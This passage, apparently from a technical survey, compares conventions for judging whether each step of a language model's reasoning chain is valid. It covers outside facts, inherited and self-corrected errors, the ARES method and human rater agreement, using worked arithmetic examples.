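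Judging facts separately from logic gives the cleanest measure of inference. Of the 1,002 chains that Jacovi and colleagues labelled with reasonable agreement, 18.5% contained a logically incorrect step, while 77.3% contained a factual step that the Wikipedia paragraphs didn't fully support. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on whether a judge requires support for outside facts. The 77.3% figure overstates how often the models were wrong, because when the researchers looked closely at 40 of the steps for which they had found no support, 21 were true.

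Assuming that outside claims are true is risky in mathematics. One AI-written topology proof in Sun's collection relies on a false general rule about a quantity called the compactly supported Euler characteristic. The proof applies the rule correctly, so a judge who assumed outside claims were true would accept the step. Under that policy, a model could justify any step by inventing a theorem.

Sun sorts the support for a step into three kinds: statements from the proof itself, substantial results from outside it, and routine background such as arithmetic. The checker may use routine background freely, but an outside result needs a reason why it applies and either a proof or a precise source.

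Sun illustrates this with the standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, which starts by assuming that it equals a fraction a/b. One step is that a is even because a² is even. This step uses two facts from the proof, that a is an integer and that a² is even, along with an outside rule that an integer with an even square is itself even. A later step replaces a with 2k to get 2b² = (2k)² = 4k², using only earlier equations and routine algebra.

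This is a more careful version of the common-knowledge rule, but it still requires a decision about which statements are trivial. Sun accepts that this threshold has to be set to suit the purpose. A mathematician might well count the rule about even squares as routine, whereas a textbook for beginners would prove it.

### Is an incompletely justified step invalid?

Entailment alone isn't an adequate standard for mathematical proofs, because a step can be true and follow from the context even when the writer hasn't given enough reason to believe it. For example, if the accepted axioms count as background, stating a theorem without proof is valid, and so is giving an answer without any working.

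Some graders require each step to be sufficiently justified as well as valid. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied such a standard to 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad problems. Its 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, labelled 1,860 steps. Under the instructions, a step is incorrect if it makes an unfounded leap, cites a theorem without meeting its conditions, or draws a general conclusion without covering every case.

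A missing case is hard to score step by step because there is no sentence to mark wrong, so the annotators had to mark the step that states the conclusion as incorrect. Their instructions describe a proof about all real numbers that handles positive and negative numbers separately. If the argument for positive numbers covers only the positive integers, the step that concludes the positive case is incorrect.

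The standard doesn't require a writer to spell out everything. If a solution proved one case and said the other followed by a similar argument, the annotators were told not to fail it automatically, but to check that the earlier argument carried over. Sun similarly lets the checker fill in the details of a step, but only by following the writer's approach, not by substituting a different proof. Under both rules, a gap is harmless if the method the writer indicates would fill it.

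Other graders mark only false claims, as the readers of the physics solutions in the first section did. Under that rule, a true but unsupported claim isn't an error. The rule is easier to apply because a reader can usually show why a step is false, whereas whether a step is "insufficiently justified" depends on the audience. It also avoids penalizing a brief but competent solution. Its weakness is that a model can skip the hard part of a proof and assert the result.

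Sun's checker distinguishes errors from gaps by giving each step one of three labels. A step is "verified" if the checker could write out a complete justification, "flawed" if it has an explicit fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and "open" if the checker can neither justify nor refute it. The proof passes only if every step is verified, so a single open step makes it fail. Unlike a 0 or 1 for each step, the label shows the author whether the problem is an error or a gap.

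A strict checker can reject proofs that experts accept. Sun tested the checker on 21 AI-written proofs of research-level results, of which experts considered 11 valid and 10 invalid. It rejected all ten invalid proofs, but also three of the valid ones, each of which relied on an unstated convention of the field. One assumed that a certain group was linear, meaning that its elements can be represented as matrices. The other two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which specialists assume are positive, although the matrix's stated properties allow them to be zero.

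A specialist reader would call those rejections mistakes, but the checker had found real gaps in the proofs as written. When Sun gave it the reference solution to the problem about the group, it accepted that proof too. For comparison, the same underlying model checked the proofs one sentence at a time without having to account for its sources. It accepted one invalid proof and rejected two valid ones. Both methods were right on 18 of the 21 proofs, so on this very small sample the stricter standard made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

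A study can also use two standards by accident. Pandit and colleagues told their human annotators that conclusions must be deducible from earlier correct steps. But their prompt for the language models they tested as judges described a correct step as one whose content is correct and "logically consistent" with the problem and the earlier steps. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions agree at a single point and then treated them as identical polynomials. The annotators rejected the step, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted it.

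Pandit and colleagues conclude that current model judges are too generous. They are probably right about this step. Even a lenient grader should fail it, because agreement at one point doesn't make two polynomials identical. But when a step is true but not fully justified, some of the disagreement may come from the instructions.

### Probable steps

A judge must also decide whether a conclusion follows when the earlier steps make it only likely. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model asked whether more people each year visit Taco Bell than Roy Rogers, two American fast-food chains. The model writes that Taco Bell has thousands of locations and Roy Rogers fewer than 500, and concludes that Taco Bell gets more visitors. Jacovi and colleagues list this as correct, although the earlier steps don't entail it, since each Roy Rogers could be far busier than each Taco Bell.

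Another of their examples estimates total US salaries by multiplying income per person by the number of full-time employees. They also list this as correct, although it works only if the average full-time employee earns the same as the average person and we ignore part-time workers.

They do reject some steps, however. When asked whether a black widow would have a use for peaches, a model wrote that a black widow is a spider, that peaches are a fruit, and that a black widow would therefore have a use for peaches. They list the last step as a logical error.

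These examples come from the pilot stage, so they don't show how often the final labels were lenient. They suggest that a step counted as following if the stated facts gave a reasonable person good grounds for the conclusion. This standard is looser than entailment, which both the Taco Bell step and the peaches step would fail, but stricter than mere compatibility, which both would pass because neither conclusion contradicts what came before.

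That is a sensible standard for such questions, which often have no deductive answer, but it makes the verdict on a chain harder to interpret. A chain of entailed steps is as certain as its premises, but if each of ten steps is only 90% likely given the ones before it, all ten are true only about 35% of the time.

Prasad and colleagues tried to make a relaxed standard precise. They wanted to allow for steps that leave out a premise, as informal reasoning often does. Their relaxed score compares how probable a trained language model finds the conclusion with and without the premises:

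score = log(probability with the premises) − log(probability without them)

The score is high when the premises make the conclusion much easier to predict, which doesn't make the conclusion true. If the premises raise its probability from 1% to 20%, the score is log 20, a large positive number, even though the model still gives some other continuation a higher probability. For example, "the street is wet" could give "it rained last night" a high score when someone had actually washed the street. The paper also reports a stricter score, the probability that the premises entail the conclusion, which is low when the premises neither support nor contradict the conclusion.

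### Irrelevant and repeated steps

An irrelevant step may still follow from the premises. For example, "Fae is a mammal" is entailed but doesn't help, so it passes under a pure validity score. An irrelevant remark that isn't entailed is harder to classify. If a solution to a problem about apples mentions that apples are popular in autumn, the question doesn't support the remark, but the solution doesn't depend on it either.

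Read literally, the all-steps rule fails a chain even if the only step that doesn't follow is irrelevant. Jacovi and colleagues exempt irrelevant steps from the verdict, which seems fairer but requires judging relevance reliably. The choice hardly mattered in their data, because annotators considered 98.6% of steps relevant. It would matter more in long chains that include abandoned ideas.

Valid but unhelpful steps can still be a sign of trouble. Saparov and He found that when InstructGPT failed to complete a proof, its first departure from the reference steps was usually an atomic, strictly valid but misleading inference, and much less often an invalid one. The model drew a correct conclusion that led away from the goal, then often failed to return to the proof. Validity scoring counts that step as correct and records a failure only if a later step doesn't follow. If the chain stops after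 proving several true things about Fae but nothing about her diet, every step is still valid.

Repeating an earlier step is a fault in an explanation, but it doesn't make the step invalid. Prasad and colleagues score repetition separately. They estimate how much each new step helps predict the model's final answer, given the steps before it, and a restatement should add almost nothing. Separating this score from correctness seems right, because marking repeated steps invalid would make it impossible to tell a long-winded model from one that reasons badly.

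### Not contradicting is weaker than following

Lee and Hockenmaier note that some researchers call a step valid if it doesn't contradict the earlier steps, even if it doesn't follow from them. Let K be everything the step may use as a premise.

- A step follows from K if K and the denial of the step cannot be true together.
- A step is compatible with K if K and the step can be true together.

If the earlier steps are consistent, any step that follows from them is also compatible with them, but most compatible steps don't follow. For example, if all we know is that Ann is in Europe, "Ann is in Paris" and "Ann is in Rome" are both compatible with that, but neither follows from it. A judge who looks only for contradictions will pass either step, as well as an unrelated claim about the price of copper.

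The weaker test is useful because chains often introduce new facts, which don't follow from earlier steps but still shouldn't contradict them. Prasad and colleagues combine the two tests by checking whether the premises stated within a step entail its conclusion, and whether that conclusion contradicts anything earlier.

Their contradiction check is weaker still, because it compares the new conclusion with only one earlier statement at a time. Suppose the earlier statements are "All of Ann's cats are black" and "Felix is Ann's cat," and the new conclusion is "Felix is white." The conclusion contradicts the two statements together but neither one alone, so even a perfect pairwise check would miss it.

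When the premises contradict one another, the two standards give opposite results for every conclusion. Suppose a question says that every ticket costs 8 dollars and also that two tickets cost 18 dollars, with no other charges. These can't both be true, so there is no situation in which the premises are true and a conclusion is false. By definition, then, every conclusion follows. It follows that five tickets cost 40 dollars and that they cost 45, as does any claim unrelated to tickets. Under the compatibility test, no conclusion passes, because nothing can be true together with contradictory premises.

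Requiring minimal premises doesn't remove the difficulty. The two contradictory ticket prices together entail the claim about the moon, and neither does alone, so in classical logic they satisfy both verifiability and minimality. In practice, no sensible judge would cite ticket prices as grounds for a claim about the moon, because they're irrelevant to it. But the formal definition doesn't require relevance, and a logic solver doesn't check for it. It's safer to check whether the premises are consistent before judging any step, and to withhold the verdict if they aren't.

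### One chain, two verdicts

Here is an invented problem. A café opens every day in November except Mondays, and sells 20 bowls of soup each day it is open. November 1 is a Sunday. How many bowls does it sell that month? A model answers:

1. November has 30 days.
2. Soup is popular in cold weather.
3. Five of the days are Mondays.
4. So the café is open on 25 days.
5. It sells 25 × 20 = 500 bowls.

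A lenient judge allows common knowledge, lets a step contain several inferences and ignores irrelevant remarks. This judge accepts step 1 as common knowledge and ignores step 2 as irrelevant. Step 3 is correct because the Mondays fall on the 2nd, 9th, 16th, 23rd and 30th. The last two steps are simple arithmetic, so the judge gives the chain a score of 1.

A strict judge accepts only the question and earlier steps as premises, allows one inference per step and exempts nothing. Step 1 fails because the question doesn't give the length of November. Step 2 fails because nothing supports it. Step 3 fails because it lists five dates and counts them in one sentence. Steps 4 and 5 pass, but the chain scores 0.

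The model could delete the remark about soup and write out the dates, but its explanation still couldn't satisfy the strict judge, because the question doesn't include the number of days in a week.

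## How are steps after an error, and errors later corrected, scored?

Here is an invented problem. A baker makes 5 trays of 12 rolls, keeps 6 rolls for herself and sells the rest in bags of 6 at 4 dollars a bag. She also sells 7 loaves at 5 dollars each. How much money does she take in? A model answers:

1. 5 trays of 12 make 60 rolls.
2. She keeps 6, so 54 are for sale.
3. 54 rolls fill 8 bags.
4. The bags bring in 8 × 4 = 32 dollars.
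5. The loaves bring in 7 × 5 = 35 dollars.
6. She takes in 32 + 35 = 67 dollars.

Step 3 is wrong because 54 rolls fill 9 bags. The correct total is 71 dollars. Step 4 follows from step 3 but is false because step 3 is false, so it is an inherited error. Step 5 depends only on the question. Step 6 uses steps 4 and 5, so it also inherits the error.

The chain fails because of step 3. Researchers disagree about what to do with the three steps after it:

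| Convention | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Share of labelled steps that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps count as premises, right or wrong | valid | invalid | valid | valid | valid | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Inferences after a bad inference are undefined | valid | invalid | undefined | undefined | undefined | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Labelling stops at the first error | valid | invalid | no label | no label | no label | 2 of 3 (67%) |
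| Inherited errors get their own label | correct | error | inherited | correct | inherited | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Only steps already found sound count as premises | sound | unsound | unsound | sound | unsound | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The "undefined" rule comes from Jacovi and colleagues. It literally covers step 5 too, even though step 5 has nothing to do with the bags. The rule applies only to inferences, so annotators would still check an outside fact in a later step against Wikipedia. Jacovi and colleagues can't have lost many labels to the rule, because their chains averaged only 3.4 steps.

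The five conventions differ only in how they treat steps after an error. An ideal judge would therefore find the same first error, if any, under all five and fail the same chains.

The step-validity rate, however, depends on the scoring convention, especially when the error comes early. Suppose step 2 of a 20-step chain is wrong and every later step depends on it. The rate is 95% if scorers treat earlier steps as correct when judging each step, 50% if they stop labelling after the error, and 5% if they count inherited errors as errors. If the only bad step is step 19 and step 20 inherits it, the three rates are 95%, 95% and 90%. Comparing step-validity rates from two papers therefore requires knowing which convention each one used.

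### Stopping at the first error

Labels in the training data for process reward models commonly stop at the first error. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that it is hard to define whether the steps after an error are correct, so they label a solution with either all 1s or a run of 1s ending in a single 0. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) keeps the convention for the same reason.

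It also has a convenient mathematical form. If rₜ is the model's probability that step t is correct given the steps before it, the probability that the first error is at step j is

(1 − rⱼ) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁

Suppose a model scores the first three steps of the baker's chain 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. The probability that step 3 is the first error is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%. The probability that the chain has no error is at most 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20, or about 17%, whatever scores the later steps get.

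ProcessBench, a widely used set of labelled maths solutions, tests judges in the same way. It measures how often a judge names the right step in a flawed solution and how often it passes a flawless one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so a judge that gets 60% and 90% scores 72%, and a judge that passes everything scores 0. A judge that blamed step 4 for the baker's error would get no credit, even if it had detected an error in the number of bags.

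However, the labels leave out information. If step 5 had given the income from the loaves as 40 dollars, the chain would contain two unrelated mistakes but have exactly the same labels. Such data also contains no labelled steps after an error, so it's unclear what the scores of a process reward model trained on it mean for those steps.

### Following the error through the chain

Mukherjee and colleagues label later steps using the links between each step and its minimal premises. They first look for errors that originate in a step, such as a miscalculation. A program then follows the links and marks a step as an "accumulation error" if it contains no error of its own but rests on an incorrect premise.

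These labels are the most useful for repairing the chain. In the baker's case, step 3 needs correcting, steps 4 and 6 need recalculating, and step 5 can stay.

Language models are poor at finding inherited errors without this help. Mukherjee and colleagues tested them on GSM8K solutions with wrong final answers, using reference labels that OpenAI's o1-preview produced and the researchers spot-checked. When GPT-4o labelled each step from everything written so far, it recognised 48% of the original errors and only 13% of the inherited ones. When it found the premises first and the program followed the links, the figures were 55% and 45%. For Llama 3.1 70B, recognition of inherited errors rose from 12% to 58%. Much of that gain probably comes from the program, which can label inherited errors without further judgement if the model has found the original error and the links are right.

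However, false alarms became slightly more common, as accuracy on correct steps fell from 96% to 94% for GPT-4o and from 97% to 89% for Llama. One early mistake can lead to many inherited errors in a long solution, so the researchers averaged within each solution before averaging across solutions.

### Trusting only the steps that have passed

ARES, the method that You and colleagues propose, removes doubtful steps from the premises before judging later ones. Because a judge is often unsure about a step, ARES keeps such a step some of the time, in proportion to how likely it is to follow.

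In the experiments, the entailment model was a language model that judged how likely a claim was to follow from its premises. It chose one of seven answers, from "very likely" (scored as 1) to "very unlikely" (scored as 0). One pass through a chain goes like this:

1. Choose at random which statements in the context to keep. Each has a set probability of being kept, 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. Ask the entailment model how probable it is that the kept statements entail the first step, and record the answer.
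3. Keep that step as a premise with exactly that probability. If the answer was 0.8, the step stays in 80% of passes.
4. Do the same for each later step, using only the statements and steps kept so far.

ARES repeats the pass N times and averages the recorded probabilities for each step. The average estimates the step's stability score,

τₖ = Σ (probability of keeping the set α) × E(α, step k)

where the sum runs over every possible set α of earlier statements and steps, and E is the entailment model's output. Calculating the sum exactly would mean checking 2ʳ sets for a step with r statements and steps before it, which is why ARES samples them. If a step's score falls below a threshold chosen on labelled examples, ARES marks the step as an error.

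Suppose the entailment model gives step 3 of the baker's chain a probability of 0.2 and is right and certain about everything else, and that ARES keeps the whole context. Step 3 stays in a fifth of the passes. In those passes, step 4 follows from it and scores 1. In the others, nothing supports 8 bags, so step 4 scores 0 and drops out, which brings its average to 0.2. Step 6 needs step 4, so it also averages 0.2. The six scores are 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2, 1 and 0.2.

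These scores shouldn't be multiplied together, because that counts the same uncertainty three times. The product is 0.008, but the scores reflect uncertainty only about step 3, which has an estimated one-in-five chance of being right. The lowest score, 0.2, is a better summary here.

The number of passes comes from a standard bound on averages, Hoeffding's inequality. For one step, the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2Nε²). For m steps, the chance that any estimate is that far off is at most m times as large. Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for N gives

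N ≥ log(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

with the natural logarithm. For 10 steps and ε = δ = 0.1, this is log(200)/0.02, or 265 passes. With that many, there is at least a 90% chance that all ten estimates are within 0.1 of the true scores. Length matters little, since a 200-step chain needs 415 passes, but halving ε to 0.05 raises the 10-step figure to 1,060.

You et al. describe this as a certified guarantee, but it covers only sampling error. If the entailment model wrongly accepts step 3 every time, extra passes will give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

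The full number of passes is rarely necessary, because the program can reuse an answer when the same premises come up again. ARES used 3% to 31% of the samples the bound requires. Loosening ε to 0.4, which takes only 17 passes for 10 steps, barely changed results on artificial puzzles but lowered macro-F1 on PRMBench from 0.64 to 0.60.

### What ARES gains, and where

The clearest gains are on the artificial puzzles with rules such as "D8 leads to U8". A program deletes one rule that the chain needs, which makes every claim from that point on unsound. These are the macro-F1 scores with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the whole context kept:

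| What the judge sees | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES: context and claims that passed | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Context and all earlier claims | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Context only | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Whole chain at once | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

At 50 steps, ARES still scored 0.89, while judging from all earlier claims scored 0.34.

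The scores in the second row are low partly because the judge and the reference labels define errors differently. The labels count every inherited error as an error, but a judge that accepts earlier claims as premises is supposed to pass those steps. ARES's advantage disappeared when You and colleagues instead inserted false rules that no later claim used. With one such rule among five valid claims, the whole-chain judge scored a perfect 1.00, the judge with all earlier claims 0.98, and ARES 0.97.

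With a perfect judge, ARES and "context only" would give identical labels, because every step that ARES keeps already follows from the context. GPT-4o-mini is an imperfect judge, and ARES lets it check long inferences in short stages while keeping out bad premises.

That equivalence has an odd result in the die problem, where two miscounts cancelled out and the model got the right answer, 25%. A perfect judge using ARES would reject both miscounts but accept the answer, because 25% does follow from the question. Following the premise links would instead mark the answer as an inherited error. I expect most readers would prefer that label, because the argument given for 25% is bad.

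On solutions written by models without planted gaps, the advantage is much smaller and sometimes absent:

| Benchmark and judge | ARES | All earlier claims | Whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

On PRMBench, asking a language model to judge the whole solution at once did as well as ARES or better. On DeltaBench, which has longer chains, this approach did badly with GPT-4o-mini, perhaps partly because of formatting, since the judge sometimes returned the wrong number of scores. You et al. suggest that errors spread less in these solutions and that annotators didn't always mark those that did spread.

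Planted errors may be easier to find in general. In the experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors, but 65% in solutions with the model's own errors. The puzzle results show that ARES applies its convention well on long chains, but they are therefore weaker evidence that it would find many more errors in ordinary chains.

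### When the model corrects itself

So far, the model never noticed its mistake. Recent reasoning models often try an approach, abandon it, or go back and fix an error. Suppose that after step 4 the baker's chain had continued:

5. Wait, 9 × 6 = 54, so there are 9 bags, and they bring in 36 dollars.
6. The loaves bring in 35 dollars.
7. She takes in 36 + 35 = 71 dollars.

The chain now contains two false steps and also a complete, correct solution. There are at least three ways to score it. A strict rule fails any chain with a step that doesn't hold. A more lenient rule exempts exploration unless it asserts something false. The most lenient rule passes the chain if a valid path leads from the premises to the conclusion, whatever else is in the text.

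| What the chain contains | Strict rule | Exploration exempt | Valid path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct solution, plus a guess that the model checks and drops ("Maybe she sells all 60. No, she keeps 6.") | fails | passes | passes |
| A correct solution, plus a false claim that the model later corrects | fails | fails | passes |
| A correct solution, plus a false remark that it never uses | fails | fails | passes |
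| A right answer that rests on two errors that cancel | fails | fails | fails |

The strict rule is the easiest to apply, because the judge doesn't have to decide whether a sentence is a guess, whether the model has withdrawn it, or whether the answer depends on it. It also suits cases where someone acts on the steps as they appear. For example, if a model has already ordered 8 bags, correcting the number afterwards doesn't cancel the order.

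But it gives a model no credit for checking its work. The corrected chain gets the same 0 as the original, and a model that explores for hundreds of steps will almost never pass.

Yeadon and colleagues don't label exploration as an error in physics solutions. A model can apply conservation of energy correctly, then drop it because it doesn't help, without being marked wrong. Applying it incorrectly is an error, even if the model then abandons the approach. Any other false claim also counts as an error, even if the model later corrects it or never uses it.

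They record the first false step because deciding which error was responsible for the answer would require a second, less reliable judgement. In one of their training examples, the solution misreads a height of R as 2R in step 2 and then uses 2R consistently. It makes a separate mistake in step 7 that determines the numerical answer, but annotators had to mark step 2. It is still hard to tell a guess from a claim, and exploration caused more disagreement than anything else when the annotators discussed their pilot labels.

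The rule also counts many errors that don't affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step by what the error did:

- In 8, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring. In a problem about quantum channels, for example, a model claimed that a certain matrix had rank 1, and several steps later calculated that its rank was d and used the right value.
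- In 7, the error was in a side remark. One model described the phase of a transmitted wave incorrectly when the question asked only for its amplitude.
- In 7, the error was in the calculation but didn't change the result. One model introduced the same unwanted factor, which is always 1 or −1, in two places, so it cancelled.
- In 2, the argument for the answer was simply wrong and the model was lucky.

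Under the valid-path rule, the 15 solutions in the first two groups could pass, provided that nothing else was wrong with them. The share of right answers with failed reasoning would then drop from 24 in 154 to 9 in 154, or from about 16% to 6%. The estimate is rough because the labels record only the first false step and don't penalise gaps. Still, the difference is big, and a reader might not notice the choice of rule in the methods section. The solutions weren't rambling drafts, since the researchers had asked for numbered steps with one logical operation in each.

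### Is one valid path enough?

Saparov and He use the valid-path rule to score proofs for puzzles like the one about Fae the cat. They note that a proof can count as correct under this rule even if it contains invalid steps, as some of InstructGPT's did. In those proofs, the model made a bad or unhelpful inference and later returned to the reference proof. It was less likely to return the longer it had been off that proof. InstructGPT is a 2022 model, though, and current models have had much more training on long chains.

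The argument for the rule is that a reader wants to know whether the text establishes its conclusion. A mathematician's notebook may be full of false starts and still contain a proof, because crossing them out leaves a valid argument.

Models don't always retract steps they have abandoned. Suppose a chain calculates 67 dollars using 8 bags, calculates 71 dollars using 9 bags, and then answers 71 without saying why. A valid path leads to 71, but another part of the chain reaches 67 with equal confidence, and the text gives the reader no reason to prefer either. A long enough chain could contain a valid path to the right answer largely because it tried everything. It would be sensible to also require the model to reject any claim that conflicts with the path.

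The scorer also has to find the path. A program could do that for the simple sentences that Saparov and He used, but in ordinary text a generous judge may connect steps that the model never connected.

Some of the conventions for inherited errors can also help with corrected errors. With premise links, a judge can start from the answer and trace back through the steps it depends on. In the corrected baker's chain, step 7 leads back to steps 5 and 6 and never reaches the claim about 8 bags. Similarly, ARES would reject steps 3 and 4 but still give the final step a high score. Its score for the final step can therefore serve as a version of the valid-path rule, and its lowest step score works like the strict rule.

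First-error labels don't distinguish a chain that corrects its error from one that doesn't. If the error is in the third step, both get 1, 1, 0 and no labels after that. A system that picks solutions by their lowest step score may also reject the corrected chain in favour of one with no visible mistakes but a worse argument.

### Labelling the recovery

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give each step two labels. The first marks whether the step itself adds incorrect or unsupported information, and the second marks whether such information has corrupted the reasoning up to that point. The second label can return to 0 when the model corrects itself.

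Here is how I'd label the two versions of the baker's chain, with 1 for a problem:

| Chain | Does this step add an error? | Is the reasoning so far corrupted? |
|---|---|---|
| Never corrected (6 steps) | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Corrected at step 5 (7 steps) | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The labels for individual steps are nearly identical, but the running labels show that one chain recovered and the other didn't. The running labels also score the loaves calculation differently than the other conventions do. In the uncorrected chain, that step is fine on its own, but the reasoning as a whole is still corrupted when the model writes it.

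Lu and colleagues had Claude 4.5 label about 200,000 steps from three fairly small models, counting each sentence as a step. The two rates are far apart:

| Model | Average steps per chain | Steps that add an error | Steps at which the reasoning so far is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23 | 39% | 59% |
| Qwen | 18 | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 14% | 28% |

The DeepSeek model's reasoning was corrupted at twice as many steps as those that added an error. We can't tell from these averages how often a chain recovered, because an error near the end leaves few corrupted steps after it, just as a recovery does.

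The labels depend partly on the final answer. Lu and colleagues checked whether each answer was correct and used the result to guide the labelling, then removed chains whose labels changed in ways they considered illogical. This probably makes the labels more consistent, but it could also lead to wrong labels for chains that reach the right answer by luck. A labeller who knows that 25% is the correct answer to the die problem might mark the reasoning as recovered by the last step, although the model never corrected either miscount.

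## How do human raters judge the steps, and how far do they agree?

Researchers use human labels to score chains and to test automatic judges, so mistakes in the labels affect both. Even a well-designed scoring rule is of little use if two careful people using it score the same chain differently.

### One protocol from start to finish

Jacovi and colleagues published the exact questions they put to the raters who labelled REVEAL. They gave three language models questions from four existing datasets. Some of these questions need general knowledge, some require linking two facts about people or places, some ask whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and some ask for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. The models answered with chains of thought, and each sentence counted as a step.

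The first rating task was about logic. For each step in a chain, the rater answered these questions:

1. Is the step relevant to answering the question?
2. Does it bring in new information, make a logical inference, or both?
3. Considering only the inference, is it consistent with the previous steps?
4. What are the reasons for these ratings?

In the second task, the rater checked the grounding of only those steps that brought in outside facts. The rater compared each of these steps with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and recorded whether each paragraph fully supported it, partly supported it, contradicted it or did none of these. They stopped at the first paragraph that fully supported or contradicted the step, and again wrote a reason.

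Jacovi and colleagues had raters check facts and judge inferences in separate tasks because the two need different kinds of attention. Checking a fact requires reading one paragraph closely and ignoring everything else, while judging an inference requires following the whole argument and using background knowledge. The separation also let some raters work on only one of the tasks.

Thirteen English speakers rated the items after three practice rounds, whose labels the researchers discarded. Five people rated each item in each task, except for about 5% of the labels, which the researchers filled in themselves with three ratings each. Each step took 5 to 10 minutes to rate. If that is the time for one rater, five raters would spend 100 to 200 minutes in total on a four-step chain.

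The third question asks whether a step is "consistent" with the previous steps, which is a weaker requirement than the paper's definition of a correct inference as one that can be drawn from them. The answer options do mention a "correct inference", so most raters probably understood what was meant, but the wording may have encouraged some to pass steps that were only plausible.

### What alpha and kappa measure

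The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. This can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each pass 90% of steps, chosen at random without reading them. They will both pass a step 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of steps.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. For two raters,

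κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two real raters also pass 90% of steps each, and agree on 90%, then κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Their agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Unlike kappa, it works for any number of raters, even if some skip items. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

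The REVEAL raters reached an alpha of 0.46 on logic and 0.49 on grounding. If raters pass 85% of inferences, roughly the share that passed in the published data, two raters would disagree on about 25% of inferences by chance. The logic alpha of 0.46 would then mean that they disagree on about 14% and agree on the other 86%.

Most of the 86% agreement comes from inferences that both raters pass, which is why it looks much better than the alpha of 0.46. On the same assumptions, both raters fail about 8% of inferences and only one fails another 14%. So when at least one rater objects to a step, both object only a little over a third of the time. That is a problem for a score in which a single objection fails the chain.

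Some papers report only raw percentage agreement. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tests models on altered versions of familiar puzzles, three people labelled errors in the reasoning steps, and each pair agreed on between 89% and 93% of their labels. We can't tell how far that exceeds chance without knowing how often they marked an error.

### What the REVEAL raters disagreed about

Jacovi and colleagues treated a step as disputed if fewer than three raters chose the same label for its logic or its grounding. They set aside the 224 chains (18%) that had a disputed step, leaving 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps.

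Only about 6% of the steps (251 of 4,207) were disputed. The share of chains removed is three times as high because one disputed step removes the whole chain.

The test for disputes was also fairly lenient, because a 3–2 split on an inference counted as agreement. If all five raters judged an inference "correct" or "incorrect", at least three had to agree, so it could be disputed only if some of them gave no verdict on its logic, for example because they thought the step stated a fact.

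The researchers read the disputed steps and the raters' written reasons, and assigned each step one or more causes:

| Cause of the dispute | Disputed inferences (52) | Disputed facts (199) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation or units | 42% | – |
| Unclear reference or standard | 31% | 13% |
| Invalid inference in an earlier step | 29% | 0.5% |
| Whether the step is relevant | 23% | – |
| World knowledge or general inference | 15% | 26% |
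| Specialised knowledge | 8% | 13% |
| What the rating categories mean | – | 24% |
| A claim stated too firmly | – | 13% |

Calculation's place at the top is surprising, since arithmetic is usually easy to check. The estimation questions may be part of the reason, because they involve rounding and converting units.

The third row shows how one disagreement can lead to another. REVEAL leaves inferences after an invalid one undefined, so raters who disagree about whether step 3 is valid will also disagree about whether step 4 should have a verdict.

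Jacovi and colleagues think better instructions would settle some of these disputes, especially instructions on when to use world knowledge. They also suggest recruiting raters who know the subject, such as sports or science.

### Agreeing that there is an error, but not where

Yeadon and colleagues used subject experts to judge their physics solutions, beginning with a pilot on nine questions. To provide worked examples, the lead author labelled the solutions to three of the questions, and also recorded a training video. Six people then independently labelled the 18 solutions to the other six questions.

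In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and language models labelled all of them. Here is how often pairs of raters agreed in the pilot, and how often the physicists agreed with the models in the main study:

| Question | Pairs of raters in the pilot | Physicists and models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
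| Which step contains the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% |

The bottom right figure covers only solutions where both the physicist and the models named a step. Picking steps at random would have given 15.1% agreement, so agreement corrected for chance, as in kappa, was about 0.43.

Raters disagree partly because an error may start in one step and become explicit only in the next. Yeadon and colleagues found that either of two neighbouring steps could often be defended as the first error. Allowing a difference of one step raised agreement in the pilot from 43.4% to 64.3%, though this looser test also makes chance agreement more likely.

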